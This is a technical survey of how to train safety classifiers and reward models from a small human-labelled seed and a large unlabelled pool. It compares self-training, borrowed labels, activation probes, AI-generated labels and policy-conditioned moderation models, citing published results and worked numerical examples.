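FlexMatch and SoftMatch are variants of FixMatch with more flexible thresholds, and FineSSL was designed for pretrained models. On DINOv2, these three methods and FixMatch all scored at least 5 points below the seed-only baseline. Zhang and colleagues did get a consistent average gain from the pool. They fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 in two ways each, had the four resulting models vote on every unlabelled image, and trained a fresh model on the votes. Some of that gain comes from combining two pretrained models, which a developer could also do without a pool. Their main comparison does not include an ensemble of CLIP and DINOv2 trained on the seed alone.

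For text, the closest equivalent is *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models* (Shi, Tonolini and colleagues, 2023), which compared five self-training methods with continued pretraining. Continued pretraining hides words in the pool's texts, trains the model to predict them and then fine-tunes it on the seed. It uses no pseudo-labels, so the model cannot reinforce its own labelling mistakes. All methods started from RoBERTa-base, a small pretrained language model. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes and over five draws of the seed.

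| Dataset and number of labels | Seed-only | FixMatch | Best of five self-training methods | Continued pretraining | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, 20 | 83.3% | 93.4% | 94.4% | 86.9% | 93.9% |
| SST-2 film review extracts, 40 | 74.7% | 37.3% | 75.0% | 82.6% | 93.0% |
| AG News, 40 | 84.6% | 75.6% | 87.5% | 84.0% | 94.8% |
| Amazon reviews, 250 | 53.1% | 55.9% | 56.6% | 58.4% | 65.0% |
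| Yahoo questions, 500 | 65.4% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 68.8% | 75.3% |

Continued pretraining beat the seed-only baseline on four of the five datasets and scored 0.6 points below it on the other. Self-training gained much more on IMDB, but on SST-2 FixMatch scored half as much as the baseline. The "best of five" column overstates the gain a developer could expect from self-training, because they would not know in advance which method to pick. The validation data were again large, with 2,000 labelled reviews for IMDB compared with 20 in the seed.

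### When the seed-only baseline wins

The seed-only baseline tends to beat semi-supervised training when the classes do not form clusters. Zhang and colleagues found that SoftMatch, a semi-supervised method, raised CLIP's accuracy from 59.5% to 78.7% at sorting aerial and satellite images into 45 kinds of scene, with one label for each kind. But SoftMatch lowered accuracy from 60.1% to 42.9% when the task was to judge distance in driving scenes, with five labels for each of four classes. A pretrained model probably represents images of the same kind of scene similarly, whereas two similar streets can belong to different distance classes. A rule that forbids working instructions for an attack but allows general explanations is more like the distance task.

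Training on the seed alone can also beat self-training when the pool is small compared with the seed. Shi and colleagues found that on Amazon reviews, self-training needed about 5,000 unlabelled reviews to beat training on 100 labels alone, and about 100,000 to beat training on 10,000. When the pool was small but the seed was not, self-training fell below the baseline in 33% of cases on IMDB and in 54% to 67% on three other datasets, while continued pretraining never did. By this measure, the developer's 100,000 prompts are more than enough for 200 labels, although Shi and colleagues used roughly balanced datasets.

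Adding an unlabelled pool from a different source can give worse results than training on the seed alone. With 100 labelled extracts from SST-2 and a pool of full-length IMDB reviews, FlexMatch scored 46.7%, compared with 84.0% for the seed alone. Continued pretraining on the same reviews scored 88.5%. Self-training may also fail when the seed is very small. With four labelled reviews, it did no better than guessing once the pool reached 500 examples.

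Using the unlabelled pool works better than training on the seed alone when the pool is large, comes from the same source as the seed and contains classes that a pretrained model already separates fairly well. Larger language models can benefit too. *Semi-supervised Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlabelled data improved GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1 on seven datasets.

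### Borrowing examples from older rules

A developer who adds a rule to an existing policy usually has labels for the older rules. Balashankar and colleagues tested whether those labels can make up for a tiny seed. They fine-tuned PaLM on four rules, treated a fifth as new, and gave the model five random examples of it. They then added the 100 examples from the older rules that were most similar to those five. They measured similarity by shared words or by sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning.

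They used each of five rules in turn as the new one, on two tasks: detecting toxic Wikipedia comments and rating the morality of an action on a five-point scale. For toxicity they report the AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The table shows results averaged over the five rules, with similarity measured by sentence embeddings.

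| Examples and method | Toxicity, AUC | Morality, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None from the new rule | 0.73 | 22.9% |
| 5, full fine-tuning | 0.72 | 23.4% |
| 5, placed in the prompt | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| 5, prompt tuning | 0.77 | 23.4% |
| 5, LoRA | 0.79 | 25.4% |
| 5 + 100 similar, full fine-tuning | 0.82 | 31.5% |
| 5 + 100 similar, prompt tuning | 0.90 | 37.2% |

Training on five examples alone helped little, though LoRA and prompt tuning did better than full fine-tuning on toxicity. Adding the 100 borrowed examples made a large difference, but they had to be similar ones. With 100 random examples from the older rules, F1 on the morality task was only 24.2%. Borrowing more than 100 brought diminishing returns.

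The older rules in these tests were closely related to the new one. For example, the labels "toxic" and "obscene" have a correlation of 0.68. Balashankar and colleagues also found gains for less correlated rules, but a borrowed label was still assigned under a different rule. A developer whose new rule covers hacking could borrow labels from an older rule on fraud and have someone check the 100 examples against the new wording.

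### Probes trained on 20 to 50 examples

Sawtell and colleagues claim that even fewer labels are enough if the classifier uses the right layer. Their method, layer-enhanced classification, fits a linear probe to each layer of a language model and keeps the best probe, usually one from a middle layer. On a balanced test of safe and unsafe prompts, a probe on the 12th layer of Qwen 2.5 0.5B reached an F1 of 0.82 with five training examples, 0.87 with 15 and 0.95 at its best. GPT-4o scored 0.82 and Llama Guard 3 8B 0.71. The probes often needed about 50 examples to outperform GPT-4o at sorting unsafe prompts into categories.

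The weakness of this test is that every unsafe prompt came from SALAD, a safety benchmark, and every safe one from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Any difference between the two collections, such as length, spelling or phrasing, would help a probe get the right answer without recognising harm. GPT-4o and Llama Guard had no chance to learn these differences, so the comparison favours the probe. The score with five examples is also suspicious, because SALAD divides unsafe content into 65 fine categories and five training prompts can illustrate only a few of them. Either the model's activations already separate harmful from harmless requests in general, or the two sources are easy to tell apart, and the test cannot show which.

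The same paper also reports a test on prompt injection, in which a user tries to override a chatbot's instructions. All the examples came from one dataset, so this test avoids the problem. The probe on the 12th layer needed 55 examples to match GPT-4o's score of 0.92, while a probe on the last layer needed 1,000 to pass it. The choice of layer therefore matters a great deal, but Sawtell and colleagues compared layers on the 1,700 test examples, and a developer with 50 labels could not choose one so reliably.

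Nobody seems to have measured how easily a classifier can tell SALAD from LMSYS, but *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined other pairs in which one dataset supplied the harmful prompts and the other the harmless ones. Probes distinguished the two classes with more than 98% accuracy, and naive Bayes on words and short phrases mostly scored above 95%. The probes recognised at most 31% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from another source. They also flagged between 63% and 92% of requests that the researchers had made harmless by changing a few words, such as replacing "bomb" with "bread".

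Results from 2026 are more favourable, although they don't remove the concern. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that probes for harmful intent reached an AUC above 0.9, both on data like the training set and on held-out evaluations. The disagreement may come partly from the measure, because AUC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, while accuracy also depends on the decision threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. Its probes clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of this advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that probes transferred better between datasets after a simple change, which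 was to add an instruction to classify the text before reading the activations. This helped even when the instruction used meaningless class names.

The developer's seed can have the same flaw as these datasets if its harmful prompts come from a benchmark and its harmless ones from the logs. Drawing both classes from the logs is safer. A quick check is to train naive Bayes on the same seed. If it does almost as well as the probe, the test may be measuring vocabulary or source rather than harmfulness.

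### Few violations, many harmless examples

Harmless examples are much easier to find than violations, and training on the extra ones can improve a probe when violations are scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers, using either equal numbers of positives and negatives or a few positives with hundreds of negatives. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

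Doubling the number of spam examples with texts from GPT-4o-mini helped the probes about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but using generated texts to increase the number 10 or 20 times made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of those texts. Probes on larger models also tended to need fewer positive examples.

These results suggest that the developer could take 1,000 random prompts from the pool, label them all harmless, and add them to the probe's training data. At a base rate of 1%, only about ten of those labels would be wrong. Based on the experiments, AUC should improve little, since the seed already contains 100 violations. But the random prompts would also train the probe on ordinary traffic, where it must avoid false alarms, and this could matter more in use than on Tyagi and Heimersheim's balanced test sets.

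## AI-generated labels for safety classifiers

Labels made under an older rule may not fit the new one. A developer can instead put the new written rule in a large language model's prompt, have the model label the pool, and train a small student model on those labels.

Because the labeller's training covers more than the seed set, it may correctly label the harmless programming questions containing the word "exploit" that self-training would mislabel. But the student also learns the labeller's systematic errors.

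### From a written policy to a student

The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the policy, including what the rule forbids, what it allows and how to decide borderline cases.
2. Have the labeller apply the policy to part of the seed, without showing it the human labels.
3. Read every disagreement. Correct the policy where its wording is unclear, and the human label where the annotator made a mistake.
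4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until rewording stops helping, then measure the labeller on the rest of the seed.
5. Label the pool, and discard or recheck doubtful labels.
6. Train the student and compare it with the seed-only baseline on human labels that neither has seen.

Suppose the developer uses 100 of the 200 seed prompts to revise the policy, and the labeller disagrees with the annotators on 14 of them. In eight, the user asks how a well-known attack works in general. The annotators allowed these prompts, but the policy forbids "help with hacking", and the labeller treated an explanation as help. Adding a sentence to the policy that allows general explanations may resolve all eight. The labeller misread four others, which rewording the policy is unlikely to fix, and the annotators mislabelled the last two.

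After the revision, the labeller will look better on these 100 prompts than it really is, because the developer wrote the new sentence to fit them. The other 100 give a fairer measure.

The human-labelled seed set has two uses. It settles what the policy means in cases the written rules leave open, because the labels record how people decided them. It also measures the AI labeller's accuracy, but a prompt is no longer a fair test if it was used to revise the policy or appears as an example in the labeller's instructions.

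More detailed instructions do not always improve AI-generated labels. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* compared three prompts for GPT-4o, ranging from plain category definitions to longer descriptions. The simplest prompt did best, though F1 averaged over the classes stayed between 0.601 and 0.613 for all three. Extra detail probably helps only when it clarifies cases that the labeller was getting wrong.

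The low base rate is also a problem for the labeller. A labeller with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% would mark 950 harmful and 990 harmless prompts in the pool as harmful, so about half of its "harmful" labels would be wrong. On the 100 harmless prompts in the seed, it would make only one mistake on average. The developer should therefore have people read a sample of the pool prompts that the labeller marked as harmful.

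Markov and colleagues used similar sampling to audit human annotators. For each category, they checked 10 texts that annotators had labelled as undesired and 10 that the model scored above 50%, because agreement on random texts was high regardless of how well the annotators had labelled.

They also had a way to find doubtful labels, which would work for AI labels too. They split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the half it wasn't trained on. They flagged every example whose label didn't match the model's score, and audited a random sample of the flagged examples. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators relabelled everything flagged. This method finds labels that don't fit the rest of the data, so it can miss mistakes that the labeller makes consistently.

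Discarding every doubtful label also removes many examples near the policy's boundary, where the student most needs training. A developer with annotation time left could use it to label these examples by hand.

Labelling the pool is cheap. In the crisis study, GPT-4o classified 6,463 tweets for $17.83, or about $2.76 per thousand. At that rate the developer's 100,000 prompts would cost about $276, although chat prompts are usually longer than tweets.

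### Labelling text and generating text

Instead of having a labeller mark the pool, a developer can have a language model generate text to fit a chosen label. This can provide 5,000 violations when the pool contains only 1,000, but the student then learns what violations look like from the model's writing rather than from the spelling, topics and phrasing of prompts that users wrote.

Markov and colleagues generated varied texts about self-harm with GPT-3 by filling a prompt template with random details. The template set the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text and the writing level, and required the text to include an arbitrary word such as "camera". Their published example also banned the phrase "self-harm", which would otherwise have given the classifier an easy clue.

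How they assigned labels also mattered. For rare categories, they put real violations in the prompt as examples and sent the generated texts to be labelled. In the experiment where a large amount of synthetic data lowered performance, they instead based the labels on what they had asked GPT-3 to write or on the examples they had shown it.

Generated examples can also be too uniform. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) trained classifiers on synthetic text to identify why a language model had refused a request, then tested them against human labels. The classifiers often gave one reason a probability close to 100%. They also predicted "training data limits" too often, probably because the synthetic examples of that reason were very generic.

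One remedy is to generate harmless texts that resemble violations. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write harmless prompts that look dangerous and others that discuss sensitive topics safely. The developer could ask for ordinary programming questions that contain "exploit", so that the word alone no longer distinguishes violations from harmless texts.

### What people did in three systems

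The safety classifiers Llama Guard, WildGuard and Aegis 2.0 were trained on data written and labelled by different mixes of people and models. For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) used AI-written responses but had people label everything. For *WildGuard*, Rao and colleagues used models for most of the writing and labelling. For *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had people label conversations and models label some of the responses.

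| | Llama Guard | WildGuard | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 13,997 | 86,759 (training only) | 34,248 |
| Prompts | Written by people | Mostly AI-generated | From existing datasets |
| Responses | AI-generated | AI-generated | AI-generated |
| Training labels | In-house experts | Mostly AI | 12 annotators and three AI models |

For Llama Guard, Meta's experts labelled each prompt and response as safe or unsafe and recorded the category of any violation. Inan and colleagues trained on three-quarters of these examples, about 50 times as many as in the developer's seed set.

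Llama Guard's training data also included extra examples derived from the human labels. The model receives the policy as part of its input, so removing the violated categories from the policy changes an example's correct label to "safe". These examples train the model to apply the policy it is given, even when that policy allows content that another forbids.

WildGuard generated harmful and harmless prompts, then instructed several language models either to comply with them or to refuse. The models did not always follow that instruction, so WildGuard used GPT-4 to label the results and moved examples to a different category when the label did not match the intended one.

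People then checked 500 of GPT-4's labels and agreed with 92% of those for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful responses. Human annotators also disagreed with each other most about harmful responses, so some of GPT-4's apparent errors there may come from cases without a clear answer.

The labels in WildGuard's training set therefore come mostly from models. Dinută and colleagues drew the "labelled" examples for their self-training experiments from this set, so those labels also come mostly from models, and the experiments do not directly show how well self-training works when it starts from a small set of human labels.

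The test set's labels are more reliable. Three people labelled each of its 1,725 prompt-response pairs, and Rao and colleagues used the majority label. They then inspected the pairs where GPT-4's label differed from the majority. This could correct some human mistakes, but not those GPT-4 also made.

On this test set, the student came close to GPT-4 or surpassed it, although it has only 7 billion parameters:

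| Task | WildGuard, F1 | GPT-4, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 0.889 | 0.879 |
| Harmful responses | 0.754 | 0.773 |
| Refusals | 0.886 | 0.924 |

The training set also included 1,888 prompts from real users, about 2% of the total, with labels based on OpenAI's moderation tool. When Rao and colleagues left these out, F1 fell by 0.103 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, but only from 0.889 to 0.887 on WildGuard's own test prompts, because those are synthetic. Developers who train on generated text should therefore test on logged user prompts.

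Each example in Aegis 2.0 received at least three human annotations, which agreed about 74% of the time. The annotators judged whole conversations, so they could label a conversation "unsafe" because the user asked for something harmful, even if the chatbot refused. Using that label for the response would teach a classifier that refusals are harmful.

Ghosh and colleagues labeled a response safe if people had judged the conversation safe. Otherwise, three language models voted on the response's label. Training the classifier on the conversation labels instead lowered its F1 on responses from 0.753 to 0.511 on WildGuard's test set and from 0.789 to 0.521 on XSTest.

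The AI labels helped because the human annotators had answered a different question. But the AI labels still depended on earlier AI labels. Ghosh and colleagues chose the three models and their instructions by how well the resulting labels matched WildGuard's predictions, and WildGuard had learned largely from GPT-4. A developer with a human-labelled seed set can instead choose the labelling model by how well its labels match the human ones.

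### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic generated most of the training data for a classifier from a written policy, called a constitution. The constitution lists categories of permitted and restricted content. In the paper's chemistry example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals.

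A language model without safety training wrote requests for each category, along with harmless and harmful responses, and another model removed accidental refusals. Sharma and colleagues added translations and paraphrases to vary the data, and harmless texts from contractors to reduce false alarms. They then fine-tuned one classifier for requests and another for responses.

The constitution partly replaces the seed because it defines the boundary that the examples illustrate. Its permitted categories give the classifier harmless examples close to the restricted ones. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new data. But if the constitution is ambiguous, the generating model can misread it the same way in thousands of examples, and detecting this still requires human labels.

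An early version of the classifiers refused far too many requests. A later version raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 380 extra refusals per 100,000 prompts, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Their successor uses a labeller and a student. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained linear probes on scores from a larger classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. These scores replaced the "harmful" and "harmless" labels of the synthetic data. Such scores are called soft labels. With q for the labeller's score and p for the student's, the usual loss is

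loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The training loss is smallest when the student's score matches the labeller's. If the labeller gives a borderline prompt a score of 0.7, the student learns to score it at about 0.7, whereas a hard label of "harmful" would push the score towards 1. Soft labels resemble the fractional counts in expectation-maximisation (EM), except that another model supplies the fractions. They also let the developer keep doubtful examples without treating them as certain.

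A probe reuses activations that the chatbot has already computed, so it adds very little computation. It can check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the experiments, the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which makes the combination more useful. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system uses 40 times less computation than their baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. This is a total refusal rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier increase of 0.38 points.

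For some comparisons, they set each classifier's decision threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This method needs no human labels, but it suits only very rare violations. In the developer's pool, flagging 0.1% would mean flagging 100 prompts. Even if all 100 were harmful, the classifier would miss the other 900 of the 1,000 harmful prompts.

### Applying the policy at run time

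A developer can also have a language model apply the policy to every new text instead of training a student classifier. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025 with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, take a policy and a text as input, reason about how the policy applies, and output a verdict. The developer can change the policy by editing the input, without retraining the model.

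According to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*, OpenAI recommends this approach in four situations:

- The harm is new or changing.
- The domain is too subtle for a small classifier.
- The developer has too few examples to train a good classifier.
- Good, explained labels matter more than speed.

The developer's new rule meets at least the first and third conditions. But the models make many mistakes. On OpenAI's internal test with several policies, the larger model was 46.3% accurate and GPT-5 was 43.2% accurate, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. These figures do not predict accuracy on the developer's single rule, which is another reason to test the model on the seed first.

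Earlier results with Llama Guard show that a few labelled examples can improve a model that takes a policy as input. Inan and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which follows a different policy from the one they had trained it on:

| Information in the prompt | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own policy | 0.837 |
| OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Category descriptions and 2 to 4 examples for each | 0.872 |

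OpenAI's own moderation tool scored 0.856 on this dataset. The examples included harmless texts that resembled violations. A developer could take such examples from the seed with little downside, as long as enough labels remain for testing.

Another way to use labels for a new policy is to fine-tune a classifier on them. Llama Guard fine-tuned on 20% of ToxicChat's training data matched an ordinary Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all of it. Training on one safety policy had greatly reduced the data Llama Guard needed to learn another.

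A student is still worthwhile when traffic is heavy or users are waiting for an answer. At the price in the crisis study, a service with a million prompts a day would pay about $2,760 a day to have GPT-4o check them all. Labeling 100,000 of them to train a student would cost about $276 once. The saving may not justify training and maintaining a student if traffic is light or the rule changes every week.

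A developer can also combine the two approaches. The classifier in the earlier base-rate example flags 5,850 of the 100,000 prompts. If a reasoning model rechecks only those, it processes about 6% of the traffic and can remove many of the 4,950 false alarms. It can't recover the 100 violations that the classifier missed, so the developer should set a lower classifier threshold than they would without the recheck.

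A reasoning model is also useful as the labeller, because when it disagrees with a seed label, the developer can read its reasoning and may find an ambiguous sentence in the policy. This reasoning is not always reliable. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard lists hallucinated reasoning among the problems observed.

### Gains over human labels alone

Zero-shot classification, in which a model applies a policy without training examples, does not always work well enough. *LLM-Based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (Meguellati, Zeghina and colleagues, 2025) found that it did worse than supervised models at detecting propaganda in memes, toxic comments and hateful memes. Much of the meaning in such material depends on context.

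Classifiers performed better when language models cleaned up the training texts and added explanations of their context. They matched approaches that use human-annotated data, at a fraction of the cost. The method mostly adds information to existing examples rather than creating new ones, so the result does not show that language models can replace people as labelers.

The crisis study tested AI labels more directly. The task was to sort tweets from ten disasters into eight to ten categories, such as damaged infrastructure or requests for help. GPT-4o labelled the whole pool without training examples. LLM-guided co-training, the study's best method with few labels, then trained two small models on GPT-4o's labels and each other's pseudo-labels. The table shows F1 averaged over the categories and disasters.

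| Human labels per category | Seed-only | Self-training | LLM-guided co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.423 | 0.448 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 0.517 | 0.548 | 0.619 |
| 25 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 0.631 |
| 50 | 0.606 | 0.655 | 0.645 |

With five labels per category, GPT-4o's labels made a large difference. When pseudo-labels from a small model trained on the seed replaced them, co-training scored 0.396, below the seed-only baseline. The gain therefore came from GPT-4o's labels, but the study did not test whether one student trained on them would have done as well as two.

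GPT-4o alone scored 0.641, and the co-trained models scored close to that regardless of how many human labels they had. Self-training exceeded GPT-4o's score with 50 labels per category. A small model trained on human labels for the entire training set scored 0.678.

GPT-4o's labels were much better for some categories than for others. On the training data, its F1 was 0.885 for injured or dead people, but 0.569 for tweets without humanitarian content and 0.276 for "other relevant information". GPT-4o had difficulty with broad categories, as EM did with the varied negative class on Reuters stories. The small models also tended to do worse on disasters where one category dominated, so a developer whose pool is 99% harmless could have the same problem. Each disaster had 224 to 954 labelled tweets for validation, far more than the 40 to 50 in the smallest seeds.

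The developer has 100 labels per class, more than the largest seed in this study, but the number of labels does not determine whether AI labels will help. In the crisis study, AI labels stopped being the best option at about the point where self-training began to outperform GPT-4o. Before labelling the pool, the developer can compare the AI labeller with the seed-only baseline on the same held-out human labels. If the AI labeller is no better than the baseline, its labels are unlikely to improve the student much.

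## Self-training of reward models on unlabelled comparisons

An unlabelled comparison is a prompt with two responses and no label indicating which is better. Such comparisons are cheap to produce because a language model writes the responses, and eight responses to one prompt form 28 pairs. Having a model answer each of the 100,000 logged prompts twice would produce 100,000 comparisons. Labelling them is expensive. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, estimate that expert labelling takes 5 to 10 minutes and costs $10 to $30 per comparison. At that rate, an expert would need 17 to 33 hours to label a seed set of 200 preference pairs.

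Comparisons avoid the base-rate problem of safety classifiers because the developer can shuffle the order of the responses, so that response A is better half the time in both the seed and the pool. However, two responses from the same model are often about equally good, and a reward model's predictions for such pairs are close to chance.

### Training on confident predictions

He and colleagues call their method Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM). It has five steps:

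1. Train a preference model on the seed.
2. Have it predict the better response in every unlabelled comparison.
3. Keep the prediction as a pseudo-label if its probability is at least 0.8.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original language model on the seed and the kept pairs together.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. He and colleagues ran three rounds.

Each round starts from the original language model because training for more than one pass over the same data is likely to cause overfitting. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference probability of 0.8 corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39 points.

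Besides removing mistakes, the confidence threshold changes the mix of training data. He et al. argue that a model trained on all of its own predictions would perform exactly as it did before, because those labels contain only the decisions it already makes. Suppose the seed model's confident predictions are mostly on pairs in which one response contains an obvious factual error. If such responses also tend to contain invented references, the next model can learn to score invented references lower, including in pairs where the seed model had low confidence.

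*West-of-N* (2024) found that naive self-training, in which a reward model labels two responses to each prompt and then trains on those labels, made the reward model worse. Results improved when each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of many responses to the same prompt. The scores in these pairs differ widely, so the model is less likely to have ranked the responses in the wrong order.

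### Results on RewardBench

He et al. combined eight public preference datasets totalling about 700,000 pairs, kept the labels for a small part as the seed and hid the other labels. They tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons in four categories, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy after the third round.

| Model and training | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
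|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, untrained | 52.0% | 44.7% | 53.3% | 59.2% | 50.8% |
| Seed-only, 43,750 labels | 68.8% | 96.1% | 40.8% | 62.4% | 76.1% |
| Self-training | 84.2% | 98.3% | 59.2% | 85.7% | 93.6% |
| All labels | 86.2% | 98.6% | 65.4% | 88.8% | 92.1% |
| Gemma-2B, untrained | 48.3% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| Seed-only, 175,000 labels | 52.4% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 31.4% | 51.6% |
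| Self-training | 62.5% | 94.4% | 35.7% | 53.8% | 66.3% |
| All labels | 65.8% | 95.0% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 68.8% |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap between the seed-only baseline and full labelling for Llama, and 76% for Gemma. Llama's gain on safety was particularly large, at 23 points. Gemma gained almost as much on safety, but it started so far below chance that it ended only slightly above, so a developer could not use it to judge safety. Self-training did not help Gemma on Chat Hard, which contains trickier conversations.

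Progress was also uneven from round to round. Gemma's accuracy on reasoning fell from 51.6% to 41.4% in the first round, then rose to 68.1% in the second. Llama reached 64.0% on Chat Hard in the second round, then lost almost five points in the third. Choosing the best round for a category requires labelled comparisons from that category.

The number of kept pairs grew as the models became more confident. Llama's confidence passed the threshold on about 51,000 of the 656,000 unlabelled pairs in the first round and on 308,000 by the third. This growth would be dangerous if the models were overconfident, but He and colleagues found that Gemma's seed model was underconfident in the middle of the probability range. After three rounds, Gemma's probabilities matched its accuracy more closely. A model trained on 200 pairs, however, may well be overconfident.

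The better reward model also produced a somewhat better chatbot. He and colleagues labelled the same pairs with both versions of the Gemma reward model, then trained a separate Gemma-2B on each set of labels by direct preference optimisation (DPO). On MT-Bench, a test of conversation that GPT-4 scores out of 10, the chatbot scored 2.29 when trained on labels from the self-trained reward model and 1.76 when trained on labels from the seed-only one.

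### Seeds of 43,750 pairs are not small

Llama's seed contained more than 200 times as many labels as the developer has. He and colleagues also chose its size to leave room for improvement. With 175,000 labels and no pool, Llama reached 83.7%, only 2.5 points below the result with all labels, so they expected unlabelled pairs to add little and used 43,750 labels instead. Self-training from this smaller seed did slightly better than training on the 175,000 labels alone, so in this setting the pool replaced about 130,000 labels.

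Part of the gain may come from longer training. All models trained for one pass over their data, so the final self-trained Llama model trained on eight times as many pairs as its seed-only baseline. The paper does not compare it with a seed-only model trained for more steps.

The pool was also unusually convenient because its comparisons came from the same eight datasets as the seed, whose builders had already chosen prompts and pairs worth labelling. Two new responses from a developer's own chatbot may differ less, or in ways the seed never covered. At least one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, has labels from an AI model, so not all the labelled pairs had human labels.

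A developer with few labels might do better to start from an existing reward model. He et al. tried this with PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that others had trained on preferences. PairRM labelled comparisons from a separate dataset and trained on them, without any new seed. Its average rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, and its safety accuracy from 39.8% to 88.9%. But self-training lowered its accuracy on Chat Hard from 53.3%, slightly better than chance, to 43.0%.

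### When confidence follows length

He et al. attribute the poor Chat Hard scores to response length. Chat favours longer responses and Chat Hard shorter ones, and a small model has difficulty scoring well on both. Self-training can strengthen a preference for length, because a model that relies on length is most confident when the lengths differ most.

Suppose the developer's 200 preference pairs come mostly from technical questions, where the more detailed answer usually won. The seed model has learned to recognise quality a little and length a lot. Its score for the longer response exceeds its score for the shorter one by

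0.8 × (extra length in hundreds of words) + 0.4 if the longer response is better, or − 0.4 if it is worse.

When two responses are the same length, the better one scores 0.4 higher. The pool has 10,000 comparisons, and in 6,000 of them one response is 250 words longer than the other.

| Pairs in the pool | Number | Score difference | Confidence | Pseudo-label | Kept at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
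| Equal length | 4,000 | 0.4 | 0.60 | Right | No |
| Longer response is better | 3,600 | 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4 | 0.92 | Right | Yes |
| Longer response is worse | 2,400 | 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 | 0.83 | Wrong | Yes |

Filtering lowers the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 76% to 60%, because the threshold removes every pair the model labelled by quality and keeps every pair it labelled by length. In all 6,000 remaining pairs, the pseudo-label favours the longer response. The next model is trained on these pairs and 200 human labels, so it will probably rely on length even more.

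A threshold of 0.9 would remove the wrong labels at first, but the longer response would still be labelled as better in all 3,600 remaining pairs. If training on them raised both weights by half, to 1.2 and 0.6, the score difference for the 2,400 wrongly labelled pairs would rise to 2.4. Their confidence would then be 0.92, so they would pass the threshold in the next round, and the filter would have contributed to this confirmation bias.

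More elaborate filters have the same weakness. *ConsistRM* (2026), a method for reward models that write out their judgement, combines the current prediction for a comparison with the average of its earlier pseudo-labels, which reduces the influence of noisy early rounds. *LEASE* (2024) trains several reward models and keeps a pseudo-label only if they are confident and their predictions vary little. Both filters remove labels that change between rounds or models, but a preference for length learned from the seed labels will be much the same in every round and model, so the filters are unlikely to remove it.

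The developer can detect the problem without further labels by counting how often the longer response wins among the kept pairs. A rate of 100% would be a clear warning, since people chose the longer response in only 60% of the pairs of unequal length in this example. Keeping the pairs with the most confident predictions within each range of length differences, instead of overall, would bring back some pairs of equal length.

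### Robot control with a few hundred labels

Self-training of reward models had worked with far smaller labelled sets in robot control. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trained simulated robots to walk, open windows and perform similar tasks. A teacher compared pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour, and a reward model learned from the teacher's choices. The model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, adds up the rewards for each clip and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two totals. Any two clips from the robot's past behaviour form an unlabelled comparison.

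SURF combines pseudo-labels with a form of consistency training, much as FixMatch does for images. It cuts a shorter clip out of each of the two clips being compared and assumes that the teacher's preference stays the same. The new clips must be equally long, because a longer one would collect more reward just from its length. The confidence threshold for accepting a pseudo-label was 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. On a walking task, a lower threshold of 0.95 gave worse results, possibly because high confidence is easier to reach with only two options.

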